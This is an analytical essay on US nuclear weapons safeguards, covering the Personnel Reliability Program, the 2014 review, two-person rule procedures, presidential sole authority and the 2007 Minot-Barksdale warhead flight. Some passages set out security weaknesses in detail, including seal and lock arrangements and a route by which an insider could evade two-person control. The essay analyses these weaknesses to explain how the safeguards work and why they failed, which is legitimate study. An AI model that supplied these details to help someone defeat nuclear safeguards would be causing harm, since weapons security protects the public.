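Abrams also attributes most of the fall in the decertification rate to declining drug use. The military adopted widespread urine testing and a "zero tolerance" policy in 1981. In a 1980 survey, 27 percent of military respondents reported using drugs in the past month. By the end of the decade, only 9 percent reported any use in the past year. The decertification rate did not drop until 1984, perhaps because testing caught existing users before it deterred new ones. Abrams found no evidence that officials had grown more lenient. Meanwhile,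 decertifications for alcohol rose, and the share due to psychiatric or behavioral problems increased from about 24 percent in 1975 to 27 percent in 1990.

According to the newspaper report *Navy eyes evaluations for nuclear clearances*, which used documents released under the Freedom of Information Act, 436 people whom the program had approved lost their security clearances in 1988, 109 of them for drug abuse. The total is probably for the Navy alone, since the services together decertified 2,294 people that year.

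The 1990 total counts people removed during the year. Abrams concluded from it that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time, but this does not follow, because the number on duty at once depends on how long each person served before anybody acted. If the average delay was three months, about 475 such people were on duty at once, and if it was two years, about 3,800. Neither estimate includes people who were never caught. Also, a technician who lost certification for lack of motivation was not necessarily unstable.

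The rates are an equally poor measure of how well the program works, because a low one could come from a healthy workforce or from inattentive commanders. They are also hard to compare with later years. For example, a rate for 2012 can't be calculated from the Air Force's head count without the number of people removed. Every service must still send the Defense Department an annual report that breaks down decertifications by region, type of position and cause. The Air Force now codes a case with several causes under whichever comes first in a fixed order. That order begins with drugs and alcohol, so a drunk-driving conviction counts under alcohol rather than crime.

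The department's recommended format for the annual report has no line for suspensions. By 2014, people in the nuclear forces complained about suspensions more than anything else.

### The 2014 Independent Review

In 2014, after missile officers had cheated on their proficiency exams, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered a review of the nuclear forces. Larry Welch, a retired general who had led the Air Force, and John Harvey, a retired admiral, headed a team of ten. The team delivered its *Independent Review of the Department of Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (Department of Defense, 2014) in June.

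The team visited six Navy and seven Air Force nuclear field activities, as well as headquarters and support organizations, and read earlier reports. Mostly it listened to people, from those on their first enlistment to senior commanders. It was as interested in perceptions as in facts because it believed that beliefs drive behavior. People cited the reliability program more often than any other requirement as a burden that got in the way of their work.

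Welch and Harvey concluded that a program meant to help commanders judge their people had turned into an exercise in checking medical records, largely to satisfy inspectors. Units suspended people for a broken finger, a sprained ankle, or an eye appointment, because the examiner might dilate their pupils and leave them temporarily sensitive to light. At some bases, a person with a clinic appointment handed over an identity card or flight-line badge and waited for the clinic to confirm that nothing disqualifying had happened. Many units suspended people for any off-base medical or dental visit, and during the routine five-year renewal of a clearance, even when there was no reason to doubt them.

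One medical authority, who served four nuclear sites, ordered a complete review of every new arrival's records, even for people who had been in the program before. This could keep a trained person from productive work for six to eight weeks. The order was only verbal, and nobody in the chain of command had objected.

These practices led some of the most conscientious people to avoid examinations and treatment they needed, because a suspension would leave their teammates short-handed. Others found they could escape an unpleasant duty by saying they were "stressed", which brought a suspension. People in the force called this "playing the card", and trainees could do it before they reached a nuclear unit.

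False reports of stress are difficult to prevent. A commander cannot easily tell whether a technician who reports stress is telling the truth, and punishing those who seem to be lying would deter some honest technicians from coming forward. Skipped medical appointments are easier to prevent. If an eye appointment no longer led to a suspension, a conscientious airman would have no reason to skip it.

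Clinics, bases and commands had added practices like these so that an inspector would never find an administrative slip. Inspections of the nuclear forces had become much heavier after 2007, when a bomber crew unknowingly flew nuclear warheads from Minot to Barksdale. Welch and Harvey did not blame the practices on the rules then in force, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Regulation* (2006).

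They concluded that the program, as units ran it, was "enormously wasteful, harmful, and does not achieve its intended purpose". They proposed that people should only have to tell a supervisor about an appointment after returning from it, and that failing to do so should be handled through military discipline. They also proposed that suspension should require an actual cause, not just the possibility of one, and that inspectors should confirm that a sound process existed instead of auditing individual records.

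The team is unlikely to be wrong that the procedures existed, because it heard similar accounts from so many bases in two services, often about written or well-known local procedures. But the chapter on the program does not give the number of people suspended, the working days lost or the number of people who avoided a doctor, and it does not compare the people the program removed with those it missed. The claim that the program failed to identify unfit people therefore rests on the professional judgment of experienced officers rather than on measurement.

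### The case for strict rules

A brief lapse in nuclear work may have no consequences on most days and very grave ones on a single day. Dumas gives the example of an impaired guard, who causes no trouble until attackers try to break in. Since nobody knows when that will happen, he argues, even a very temporary loss of reliability matters. He also points out that a widely used decongestant can produce agitation and that some allergy drugs cause dizziness and disturbed vision. By this reasoning, an afternoon off duty after an eye examination is a sensible precaution.

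Automatic rules also protect against pressure on the commander. Welch and Harvey themselves found units that were short of qualified people and determined to complete the mission whatever the consequences. A commander in that position has a strong incentive to judge a tired or medicated technician well enough to work, and a fixed rule takes that decision out of the commander's hands.

Before the deaths at Bangor, Jelly and Drizpaul did not report themselves, and their colleagues did not report them. Welch and Harvey wanted to rely more on individuals and their supervisors, but after Bangor a department might reasonably want information that does not depend on anyone's willingness to speak up. Medical records are one of the few sources of such information.

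However, the rules that people complained about in 2014 probably would not have prevented either case. The warning signs were the men's talk, drinking and behavior among friends, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that an extra check after a dental visit would have revealed them. In 2010, a Defense Science Board task force asked commanders and PRP monitors to compare the risk from medicines with that from stress over work, family and money. The commanders and monitors considered stress by far the greater concern, and Welch and Harvey heard the same four years later.

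Strict rules therefore help when they respond to a real sign of danger and affect few people, such as a rule to suspend someone after suicidal talk or to notify the commander of a sedating prescription. Suspending everyone who visits a dentist does harm because it penalizes honesty and gives people a reason to hide their health problems, which the program most needs to know about.

### What changed afterwards

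The Air Force had begun to loosen its rules before Welch and Harvey reported. In February 2014, *AF improves its personnel reliability program* (Colón-Francia and Fortner, 2014) announced changes, including the rewritten manual that dropped the bases' own requirements. Some of the practices the team heard about may have been left over from the old manual. In January 2015 the Defense Department replaced its 2006 regulation with the current manual, which bans added requirements.

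The 2014 reviews of the nuclear forces, including this one, led to many changes. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* counts 247 sub-recommendations and tracks their status as of April 2017. One change it covers concerned the guards. Welch and Harvey had argued that the PRP duplicated an existing check on every armed service member, whose commander must continually judge whether the person is fit to carry a weapon and take the weapon away if not. They wanted that standard to replace the PRP for all nuclear security forces.

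The Air Force moved its security forces from the PRP to the Arming and Use of Force program, but guards still take a drug test every year, and the same office on each base administers both programs. Airmen from other specialties who need certification stay in the PRP.

The Air Force simplified its PRP manual again in April 2024, saying it wanted certifying officials to reach decisions more efficiently. Several of the manual's rules directly address complaints from 2014.

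| Practice in 2014 | Air Force rule since 2024 |
|---|---|
| Complete review of medical records for every new arrival | For people with earlier nuclear duty, review only the period since they last performed it |
| Suspension for routine appointments | The clinic reports conditions and drugs that may affect reliability, and the commander decides |
| Suspension while the five-year clearance renewal is under way | The clearance stays valid under continuous vetting unless the government suspends or revokes it |

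Other recommendations have had less effect. Welch and Harvey thought people should stay qualified when they moved to a new station, unless there was an explicit reason for doubt. An airman who transfers between nuclear units must still complete a new questionnaire and interview, and the new commander signs a new form. The Air Force also still requires clinics and other offices to report a potential problem before the person next works with a weapon, so that commanders can act first.

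The published figures do not show whether fewer airmen now avoid the doctor. Finding out would require counts of suspensions and their causes from before and after the changes. The 2014 review did not include these counts, and the department's format for annual reports does not require them.

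## Running the two-person rule

Even though she is certified, Senior Airman Reyes may not be alone with a warhead. She works on one only in a team of at least two people who can catch each other's mistakes. Chapter 5 of *DAFI91-101* (2020), the U.S. Air Force's instruction on nuclear surety, contains the main rules for these teams.

The Air Force now states the rule's aim more modestly than before. Under the previous instruction, in force in 2013, the aim was to "make sure that a lone individual cannot" carry out a wrong act, according to the text quoted in The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*. The current aim is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The Air Force does not explain the change, but the new wording fits the rest of the chapter, which allows for moments when partners cannot see each other.

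### Who can be on a team

A commander authorizes each team member, and a supervisor verifies that the person meets five requirements. The member must:

1. hold certification for nuclear duty, under the PRP or, for guards, the Arming and Use of Force program;
2. know the nuclear surety requirements of the task;
3. be able to promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure;
4. have completed nuclear surety training;
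5. have an assignment to perform the task.

The third requirement ensures that the second person is competent to check the work, not just watch it. Suppose Reyes is replacing a part in a warhead, and the only other person free is a certified guard. The guard would notice if she visibly damaged the warhead, but probably not if she connected a cable to the wrong socket. He therefore cannot be her partner for this job, although he may be a good partner for another guard. Having two certified people in the room is not always enough to satisfy the rule.

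Team members also have to detect a wrong step promptly, because a partner who realizes the next morning that a step was wrong can report it but can no longer prevent it. The Air Force requires team members to take immediate steps to stop a wrong act and then tell a supervisor. This requirement has no exception for rank, so Reyes has to stop a sergeant as readily as another airman.

The written test measures little of this ability, because most of the required topics are general, such as security, mishap reporting and the two-person concept itself. The test comes at the end of the surety course, which an instructor teaches before someone starts nuclear work and again every 15 months. It is closed-book, with at least 20 questions and a pass mark of 80 percent, and anyone who fails must retrain and pass a different test before doing nuclear work. A supervisor who knows the job has to judge whether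 Reyes's partner would spot the wrong cable.

Requiring competence also creates a risk, because a partner who can recognize a harmful step knows how to perform one. The U.S. Air Force limits this risk by keeping some of the people with the most dangerous knowledge off the teams. It excludes anyone with access to Sigma 14, an Energy Department category of secrets about how someone might detonate a weapon without authority or prevent its authorized use. It also excludes airmen whose personnel code comes under its instruction on unauthorized launch studies.

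### No-lone zones

The two-person rule applies in any area that contains a nuclear weapon, a nuclear weapon system or a critical component. Such an area, called a no-lone zone, can be a vault, a maintenance bay or the space around a parked aircraft. Couriers who accompany weapons by air must check that the host base has marked out a zone around the plane.

The Air Force marks these zones at the entry points inside a building but forbids signs on the outside, presumably because they would show an intruder where to look. Everyone gets a safety briefing before entering. A work crew's briefing covers the task, the location of the weapons and the emergency procedures. Team members must keep enforcing the rule, even after their shift ends, until authorized people relieve them or they have secured the weapon.

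Someone who does not qualify for a team, such as an electrician repairing a light, may enter the zone only for a specific task and only with a two-person team as escort. One escort would not be enough, because nobody qualified would be watching the escort.

Entry controllers, who decide whom to let into a zone, may not form a team with someone inside it. The Air Force gives no reason, but the ban probably follows from the requirements for a team. A controller at the door cannot see what a technician is doing with her hands at the far end of the bay, so the technician would in effect be working alone. The ban also keeps entry control separate from the two-person check. Otherwise, one corrupt controller could admit a lone saboteur and make the visit look legitimate by counting as the second team member.

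### What counts as a violation

A violation occurs when a lone person in a no-lone zone has had the opportunity to tamper with or damage a weapon, even if the person did nothing. The U.S. Air Force defines opportunity as the time and physical proximity needed to tamper or cause damage. Anyone who detects a violation must report it.

Three cases show how the definition works. In each, Reyes is in a maintenance bay with an open warhead and a qualified partner, Sergeant Cole.

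**A third team member goes to the lavatory.** Airman Park, who is working with Reyes and Cole, uses a lavatory inside the zone. This is allowed as long as he cannot reach the weapon or its components from there and the others know where he is and why. Reyes and Cole still make a complete team. If they had been working without Park and Cole had gone, Reyes would have been alone with the warhead.

**A partner is briefly out of sight.** Cole has to check a fitting on the far side of a large piece of equipment, where Reyes cannot see him. The Air Force allows a brief loss of sight for a specific task if constant observation would be unsafe or physically impossible. A momentary lapse is not a violation if nobody had an opportunity to do anything wrong. The Air Force sets no limit in seconds, so the team has to judge whether Cole could have reached and interfered with something important in that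 time.

Cole leaves the bay for ten minutes to take a phone call, while Reyes sits on a stool and touches nothing. This is still a violation, because Reyes was close enough to the weapon, and alone for long enough, to tamper with it. She has to report the violation herself.

A rule against only actual tampering would be very hard to enforce, even if it might seem less harsh in the last case. The military worries most about sabotage that nobody notices during normal work. If Reyes had altered the warhead skillfully, an inspector might find nothing and conclude that she was innocent. It is much easier to establish whether Cole left the room.

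When the U.S. Air Force loses two-person control of a critical component, technicians also have to verify again that the component functions as designed. If a unit has stored or maintained a component improperly and investigators cannot rule out tampering, the Air Force withdraws the component's certification, regardless of who was at fault.

The people involved can also be punished. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) made a service member's failure to follow the team and reporting rules an offense under Article 92 of the military's criminal code. This gives Cole a reason to stay in the bay, but it may also give both team members a reason to keep quiet about an innocent lapse that nobody else saw. The PRP has the same difficulty with self-reporting.

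### When the Air Force permits deviations

The Air Force authorizes deviations from the rule in three situations: when the safety rules for a particular weapon system allow them, when an emergency poses an immediate threat to people's safety or a weapon's security, and during maintenance at a missile launch control center, when one person may watch the entrance under strict conditions.

In a fire, for example, Reyes could drag an injured Cole out of the bay without first finding him a replacement. The unit would then report the event to the wing's weapons safety office. The exception covers only immediate threats, not inconvenience or a shortage of staff.

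A war plan exercise does not count as an emergency, however urgent it feels. The Air Force had the same rule in 2013, and there are three likely reasons for it. Nothing in an exercise threatens the weapon, so nothing justifies the risk of leaving someone alone with it. Exercises are also scheduled, so a saboteur could wait for one. And crews who dropped the two-person rule in every drill would learn the wrong habit for a real crisis.

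### Locks and seals when nobody is present

Two people cannot stay with every component at all times, so when they leave, the Air Force relies on locks that no one person can open and seals that show whether someone has been inside.

Split knowledge keeps anyone from opening a lock alone. A storage vault for critical components, for example, can have two padlocks on each entrance, with nobody able to open both, or a single lock that needs two separate combinations. Alarms on the vault report to a remote post that is always staffed, in case someone tries to get in without using the locks.

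The exception for launch control centers works in a similar way. After a maintenance team has removed all the critical components, one qualified person can monitor the entrance if two combination locks secure it. If that person knows one combination and the team holds the other, the team must also fit a numbered seal and confirm its number with people off site, both when fitting it and when breaking it. If the person knows neither combination and the team members divide them among themselves, no seal is necessary. The seal is probably required in the first case because someone who already knows one combination needs only one more.

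The Air Force later tightened this passage. The original March 2020 wording referred to a monitor with "at least one" combination, although it also required the two sides to split the combinations. The current text refers to a monitor with one combination and adds that no team member may ever know both.

Seals are wires, tags or similar devices that do not keep anyone out but cannot be opened and reclosed without leaving a trace. Some carry a mark pressed into soft metal, and others lock permanently and have a unique number. Only a two-person team may install a seal or check that it is intact. The people who store unused seals must not be the ones who install them, so that an installer cannot secretly replace a broken seal with a new one. If a seal is found broken, the unit keeps control of the system, investigates, and reseals it only after checking the weapon system's integrity. Accidentally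 breaking a seal during authorized work does not require a mishap report.

A seal is a poor substitute for a second person when it protects information. The U.S. Air Force does not allow seals to replace two-person control of a component that an operational code has passed through if nobody can overwrite that code. This is probably because technicians can retest hardware after finding a broken seal, but a thief who has learned a code can use it until the military changes it.

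### The Energy Department's two levels of coverage

The Air Force mostly handles complete weapons. The Energy Department's plants assemble them and take them apart, so workers there may stand next to bare explosives that lack a finished weapon's safety features. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026), an order that replaced the 2020 version in August, has a stricter form of the rule for the most vulnerable stages.

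Its basic requirements resemble the Air Force's. Each member must be certified under the Human Reliability Program, have authorized access to the area, and have technical knowledge of the task and knowledge of the safety and security requirements. Each must also be "in a position to detect incorrect or unauthorized acts" and respond to them. The Air Force combines understanding the work and being where one can see it into one requirement, while this wording separates them.

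| | Zone coverage | Person-to-person coverage |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A weapon in the work area has no dual-lock system or other approved security system | The weapon is in an especially vulnerable state, such as with exposed conventional high explosive or accessible detonator cables |
| Where the team stands during work | In the area, able to detect a wrong act | Within about six feet of the weapon |
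| What each person does | Meets the basic requirements | Watches every operation and shares responsibility for its safety |
| How the team follows the procedure | Works from approved written steps | Hears each step read aloud, performs it and records it, in that order |

Person-to-person coverage also applies when workers connect a weapon to electrical equipment that joins its circuits, such as some testers. During assembly, conventional explosive needs this coverage from when someone opens its container until the weapon can detonate only in response to coded signals or physical conditions that its designers specified. Insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident, needs it only while workers can reach attached detonator cables. Zone coverage is enough if a cover or container prevents a lone person from immediately reaching the vulnerable parts.

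One of the two workers may read the procedure aloud, but only if both can move away from the weapon during the reading. Otherwise, a third person must read it. The department does not explain this rule, but a worker who is reading cannot watch her partner's hands. When no work is under way, the team can stand farther back if it can see anyone approaching and no one else is within about six feet.

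The Energy Department's system takes more labor where it applies, but the department doesn't have to apply it everywhere. The Air Force uses one standard and relies more on the team to judge what counts as an opportunity. The Energy Department settles some of that in advance by specifying a distance and the states of the weapon that require it. This approach suits a plant, where workers repeat known operations in fixed rooms, better than it would suit a flight line.

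### How a launch is divided

According to Burr (2025), a historian at the National Security Archive, a launch order begins with the president, who carries a laminated card, the "biscuit", with codes that prove the president's identity to the Pentagon. A military aide stays nearby with the "football", a briefcase containing war plans and emergency procedures. The order reaches the forces as an encrypted emergency action message, which crews may have to check against sealed code cards.

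In a launch control center for land-based missiles, two officers turn their keys together. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum tried this on a test console and describes it in Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011). He had to twist the key hard to the right and hold it for two seconds. In the 1980s a second control center also had to take part, and on submarines many more people shared the work.

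Aircraft have less room for a second person. Some have a separate control, called the nuclear consent function, which requires a deliberate act so that two people control the unlocking and prearming of the weapon. The Air Force does not let a pilot with only interim certification fly a single-seat fighter loaded with nuclear weapons.

These arrangements may have had gaps. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who later studied nuclear command for Congress, told Rosenbaum that he had worked out how to launch many missiles by himself. Slate gives the number as 200 in one passage and 150 in another and does not describe the method, so readers cannot assess the claim. But a gap of this kind is plausible, given the one that the 1962 survey of BOMARC found.

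### Why the rule does not bind the president

Key-turning and code checks establish only that an order is genuine, and were not designed to test whether it is wise or lawful. The U.S. Air Force lists four Defense Department standards for nuclear surety, one of which requires measures to prevent deliberate arming or launching "except upon execution of emergency war orders or when directed by competent authority." The controls exist to stop people who lack authority, and the president is the source of that authority.

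The president can order a nuclear launch without a second official's agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020), neither military advisers nor Congress has to agree, and the 2024 update does not add a requirement that they do. Advisers may give advice if the president asks, but they must then transmit the order and carry it out.

Burr traces this arrangement to August 1945, when President Truman, shocked by the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, barred further atomic bombings without his express approval. Three years later, Truman refused to hand the weapons to the military because he did not regard them as ordinary weapons. Sole authority therefore began as a restraint on commanders, but it has not always been absolute. Between 1956 and 1960, President Eisenhower approved secret instructions that let senior commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack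 had killed the president and vice president.

President Kennedy tightened control over everyone below him, notably with the coded locks, and made it easier for a president to act quickly. In early 1962 he requested a procedure to begin a nuclear strike "without prior staffing at the Pentagon" and asked exactly what he would have to say to the war room.

### Major Hering's question

Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, challenged this arrangement in 1973 while training to become a missile launch officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. He later told Radiolab (2017) he had learned there that each launch officer controlled more firepower than all the generals in history had.

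President Nixon was in the middle of the Watergate scandal when Hering asked his instructor after class one day how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president", according to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*. Hering had assumed that some check would prevent one man from ordering a launch on a whim.

The Air Force removed Hering from the course. He told a board of inquiry that his oath required him to follow lawful orders, and that he needed some way to tell whether a launch order was lawful. The Air Force replied that this was beyond his "need to know". Hering said he did have a need to know, "because I am a human being". After two years of appeals he had to leave the service, when he had been expecting promotion to lieutenant colonel.

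He became a long-haul truck driver and later a Salvation Army counselor, and he volunteered on a suicide crisis line. He told Slate that he had thought his actions were proper but had felt shame, and that he missed flying. He would ask the question again.

The Air Force had a practical reason not to answer Hering. A launch crew underground has almost no information about the crisis outside, and it could not assess a president's state of mind even if it had time. If crews could wait until they were satisfied, an enemy might doubt that the United States would retaliate. But the refusal also confirmed Hering's point, because the Air Force screened launch officers for reliability and made them act in pairs, yet had no comparable check on the president to describe.

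James Schlesinger, Nixon's defense secretary, reportedly tried to improvise a check by sending word that anyone who received an unusual order from the president should confirm it with him first. If the report is accurate, Schlesinger had appointed himself the second person. He had no clear authority to make officers choose between obeying him and obeying the president.

### The argument over sole authority

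Defenders of the present system argue mainly that it is fast. As vice president, Dick Cheney said that the president "doesn't have to check with anybody" before launching and attributed this to "the nature of the world we live in". A president who learns of incoming missiles may have only minutes to respond, and a second person whose agreement was required could be asleep, out of contact or dead.

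Keeping even one person connected has proved difficult. When President Reagan was shot in 1981, his code card ended up in a shoe at the hospital, and the aide with the nuclear football was left at the hotel. President Carter once sent his card to the dry cleaner. If officials could reach each of two people in time in 95 percent of crises, and the failures were independent, they would reach both in only about 90 percent. Naming several alternates for the second person would reduce the problem but also let a president look for the one most likely to agree.

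Another defense is that informal checks already exist. In *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization?*, published by the Air Force's Air University, Kurtz (2024) objects that critics imagine an unstable president giving the order while a powerless military does nothing. He argues that the public can count on the military's integrity. This is more convincing for generals who speak to the president than for a launch crew in a capsule, because the generals may know whether anything has happened to justify an attack. Even so, the argument relies on someone refusing an order that the system expects them to pass on. The military does not rely on integrity alone when a technician opens a warhead, which is why it has the two-person rule.

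Critics want the law to require a second judgment. Burr describes proposals to guard against a rushed decision by involving other responsible officials, and for Congress to assert its war powers more strongly. Slovic and McDermott (2026) argue in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the war in Iran raised the risk from a president with psychological traits that could lead to an indefensible nuclear attack. Kyrylenko (2026) reported in *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* that by November, more than 200 organizations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran.

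Much of the disagreement depends on who strikes first. The need for speed is a strong argument when missiles are already in the air, but it is weak when the president is considering a first strike in a war that has lasted for weeks, because there would usually be time to consult someone. The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, a bill before Congress, would require congressional approval for a first strike while leaving the president free to retaliate.

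The line is harder to draw when a president believes an enemy is about to attack. A strike to prevent that attack would be a first strike, yet the president could claim there was no time to consult Congress. Rosenbaum followed a debate among constitutional lawyers after Cheney's remarks and found that none could cite a rule requiring a president to prove such a claim to anyone.

There is also a legal dispute over how far Congress can limit the president's sole authority. If that authority comes from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, a statute might not be able to limit it. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) notes that sole authority also reflects ordinary laws, including one that lets the president direct civilian agencies to deliver weapons to the Defense Department. Congress can amend those laws. So far the obstacle has been political.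 Resistbot's *One Person Can Start a Nuclear War*, a petition in favor of the bill, says the bill has no Republican cosponsors in either chamber.

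## The 2007 flight from Minot to Barksdale

On 30 August 2007 an Air Force B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads 1,400 miles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The crew and the people who had loaded the cruise missiles under the wings believed that the missiles were unarmed, and for about 36 hours nobody knew that the warheads had left storage. The government had prohibited flights by nuclear-armed bombers in 1968 after a series of accidents, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress, Pentagon Probe Nuke Overflight*, and it moves weapons in cargo aircraft instead.

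Much of the public record comes from two sources. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) is by a panel of outside experts under Larry Welch, who later co-led the 2014 review. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008) records the hearing of 12 February 2008, at which Welch and three serving generals testified. The senators then moved to a closed session.

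### A change of plan

The Air Force was retiring a type of cruise missile and collecting the missiles at Barksdale. Each B-52 carried twelve, six under each wing on a frame called a pylon. Before a flight, technicians at Minot had to replace the nuclear warheads with dummy payloads. Minot had already sent off more than 200 missiles and its crews knew the routine by heart, according to *How warheads made an unplanned flight*, the Los Angeles Times' reprint of a Washington Post investigation.

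The plan for 30 August named two pylons. Minot's munitions staff then replaced one with another whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. The Defense Science Board found that the movement plan included this change, but the internal work documents that crews used every day did not. Those documents still listed the original pair, including the replaced pylon, which still had its six warheads because it was no longer due to move.

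Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* (2017), which draws on the Air Force investigation by Major General Douglas Raaberg, gives a different account. It reports that the swap appeared only on informal slides that an inexperienced airman prepared for meetings, while the tow crews followed an official schedule that nobody had corrected. The two accounts differ on which document was out of date, but both say that Minot was using two lists and that the crew that fetched the missiles had the wrong one.

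Senator Carl Levin, the committee's chairman, said at the hearing that a deputy maintenance chief at Minot had noticed that the pylon's number did not match. The deputy did not tell a supervisor or ask anyone to check the payload. Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell, speaking for the Air Force, called Levin's list of failures "pretty accurate".

### 29 August: from the shelter to the bomber

According to the U.S. Air Force's timeline of the two days, crews began opening the storage structures at 8:20 a.m. The breakout crew, which takes weapons out of storage, had to identify the payload of every missile there before anyone did anything else. Armed and unarmed missiles look the same from outside, so someone has to shine a flashlight through a small window in each missile and read the marking on the payload.

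The storage area held five pylons, and the crew did not examine them all, according to an Air Force background paper described in Arms Control Wonk's *An "Isolated Incident"* (2007). One airman checked the first of the two pylons due to leave and found the dummy payloads, as expected. At the second pylon, nobody was looking through a window or holding a flashlight. The airman asked a coworker beside it whether it was "good to go", and the coworker said that it was.

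The tow crew was supposed to wait for the breakout crew to finish and then verify the payloads itself. Instead, it started hooking up the trailers while the breakout crew was still working, and it never verified the payloads. At 9:25 the munitions control center approved the move without consulting a database that would have shown that one pylon was not ready. Both pylons reached the bomber by 9:44.

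The bomber's crew chief, the mechanic in charge of the aircraft, accepted the missiles without verifying the payloads. Loading lasted from 10:14 a.m. to 5:12 p.m., largely because the right-hand pylon, which carried the dummies, was hard to attach. The armed pylon went on the left wing, and the bomber stood on the flight line overnight.

### 30 August: the flight and the discovery

The aircrew arrived at 6:45 a.m. The radar navigator was supposed to check all twelve missiles but looked at only one, on the right pylon. The aircraft commander did not confirm that anyone had checked the rest. The bomber took off at 8:40 and landed at Barksdale at 11:23, and the crew left for lunch.

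A Barksdale team began taking the pylons off the aircraft at 7:20 that evening. Shortly after 8:30, an airman noticed something odd about the missiles on the left pylon and called a supervisor, who shone a flashlight through a window in one of them and saw a warhead. The other five missiles also had warheads. The five airmen present did what they could to secure the area until security forces came, and by 11:00 p.m. the pylon was in a storage structure.

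The Barksdale team had no more reason than the Minot crews to expect a warhead, but it found six because it carried out the check. This is fairly strong evidence that the written procedure was adequate and that people at Minot did not follow it properly.

Barksdale's officers alerted the Pentagon's command center. The event was classified as a "Bent Spear", the second most serious category of nuclear weapon incident, below the loss, destruction or accidental detonation of a weapon. Early on the morning of 31 August, the Air Force's chief of staff discussed the response with his staff. Air Combat Command, which ran the bomber force, appointed Raaberg to investigate the same day.

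The Air Force did not announce what had happened. In its incident report, it predicted no press interest (Spencer, Ludin and Nelson, *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons and Mistaken Shipment of Classified Missile Components*, 2012). Service members told the Military Times about it, and the paper ran a short account on 5 September.

### Guards and two-person coverage during the lost hours

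The official times show where the warheads were while nobody knew about them.

| Where the warheads were | Time | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| In transit to the bomber and during loading | 29 August, about 9 a.m. to 5:12 p.m. | The crews doing the work |
| On the bomber at Minot | To 8:40 a.m. on 30 August, about 15½ hours | The base fence and roving patrols |
| In the air | To 11:23 a.m., about 2¾ hours | An aircrew that did not know what it carried |
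| On the bomber at Barksdale | To about 8:37 p.m., about 9¼ hours | No special guard |

Darnell told the senators that the Air Force puts extra security forces around an aircraft carrying nuclear weapons, but had not done so at Minot. Four months earlier, in the Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon, Arlington, Va* (2007), reporters repeatedly asked Major General Richard Newton whether the bomber had been protected as a nuclear-armed aircraft should be. He said several times that the weapons had been secure, then conceded that the security was "not up to the standards that we would have liked".

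Neither the Defense Science Board nor the witnesses in the open hearing mentioned two-person coverage. Nobody marks out a no-lone zone around an aircraft they think is carrying dummies, so for most of the time the bomber stood on the two flight lines, a lone mechanic or guard could probably have walked up to the left wing unchallenged. Under the Air Force's current rules, an opportunity to tamper with the missiles counts as a violation in itself, but the public record does not show whether anybody had that opportunity.

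Darnell assured the committee that the weapons had always been "in the hands of America's airmen". That is relevant to theft by an outsider but gives little reassurance about insiders, who would be airmen themselves.

The physical danger was small. The pylon had no power, so the crew could not have armed or launched the missiles. Levin was more worried that the plane might crash, or that a pilot in trouble might drop the missiles without knowing they were nuclear. In written answers, the Air Force called the chance of a plutonium release in an accident "very small, albeit not zero", because these warheads use an explosive that is very hard to set off unintentionally.

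### Why certification and pairing did not help

The mistake happened even though many of those involved must have held PRP certification, since Air Combat Command withdrew it from them afterwards. Newton said the airmen knew the procedures and had trained in them, and that the investigation had found no indication of substance abuse. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that debt, mental illness or the other problems the PRP screens for played a part.

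The PRP also requires dependability, and people who skip checks are not dependable, but the program may not catch them because a commander judges an airman partly by comparison with the rest of the unit. If every tow crew hooks up early, a crew that does so will not stand out, and the commander may be the one who wants the work done faster.

Some people in the chain of custody had no nuclear training. Spencer and colleagues report that Minot's local procedure had the aircraft's crew chief sign for the missiles, although crew chiefs, unlike weapons loaders, did not train to work with nuclear weapons. At Barksdale, a load team chief who knew nuclear weapons signed for the missiles. The bomber was not certified to carry nuclear weapons. Neither the crew chief's lack of training nor the bomber's lack of certification would have mattered if the missiles had carried dummy warheads.

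Working in groups did not help either, because a second person protects a weapon only by checking independently. Two people were at the second pylon, and one asked the right question. But the coworker who answered had apparently not looked, and the airman who asked accepted the answer.

The extra guards, the no-lone zone and the requirement for a certified aircraft all depended on someone knowing that a nuclear weapon was present. Once people at Minot assumed the missiles were unarmed, all three protections lapsed at once. The payload checks were meant to test that assumption, so the assumption did not justify skipping them. The Defense Science Board found that a single checklist covered nuclear-capable missiles whatever their payload. Four groups in turn should have followed it, but they all believed the missiles were unarmed, so their checks gave far less protection than four independent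 ones would have.

No malicious insider took part in the incident, but it suggests a way for one to get around the two-person rule. Someone who could pass off an armed missile as a dummy, for instance by altering a work list, would not need to defeat guards or recruit a partner, because nobody would post guards or require a second person.

### How the checks had decayed

Minot's crews had abandoned their procedures gradually. The Defense Science Board identified a series of changes that made the work quicker but that nobody above the wing had properly reviewed.

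| Safeguard | Earlier rule or practice | By August 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the storage structure | About 45 minutes, finished before any other work began | Done while the tow crew hooked up the trailers |
| Marking of unarmed pylons | Placards on several sides and orange cones around the pylon | One sheet of paper, 8 by 10 inches, somewhere on the pylon |
| Custody transfer for bomber weapons | Serial numbers checked and a form signed at each handover | No signed form |
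| Storage | Armed and unarmed missiles kept apart, until at least 1992 | Both kinds in the same structure |

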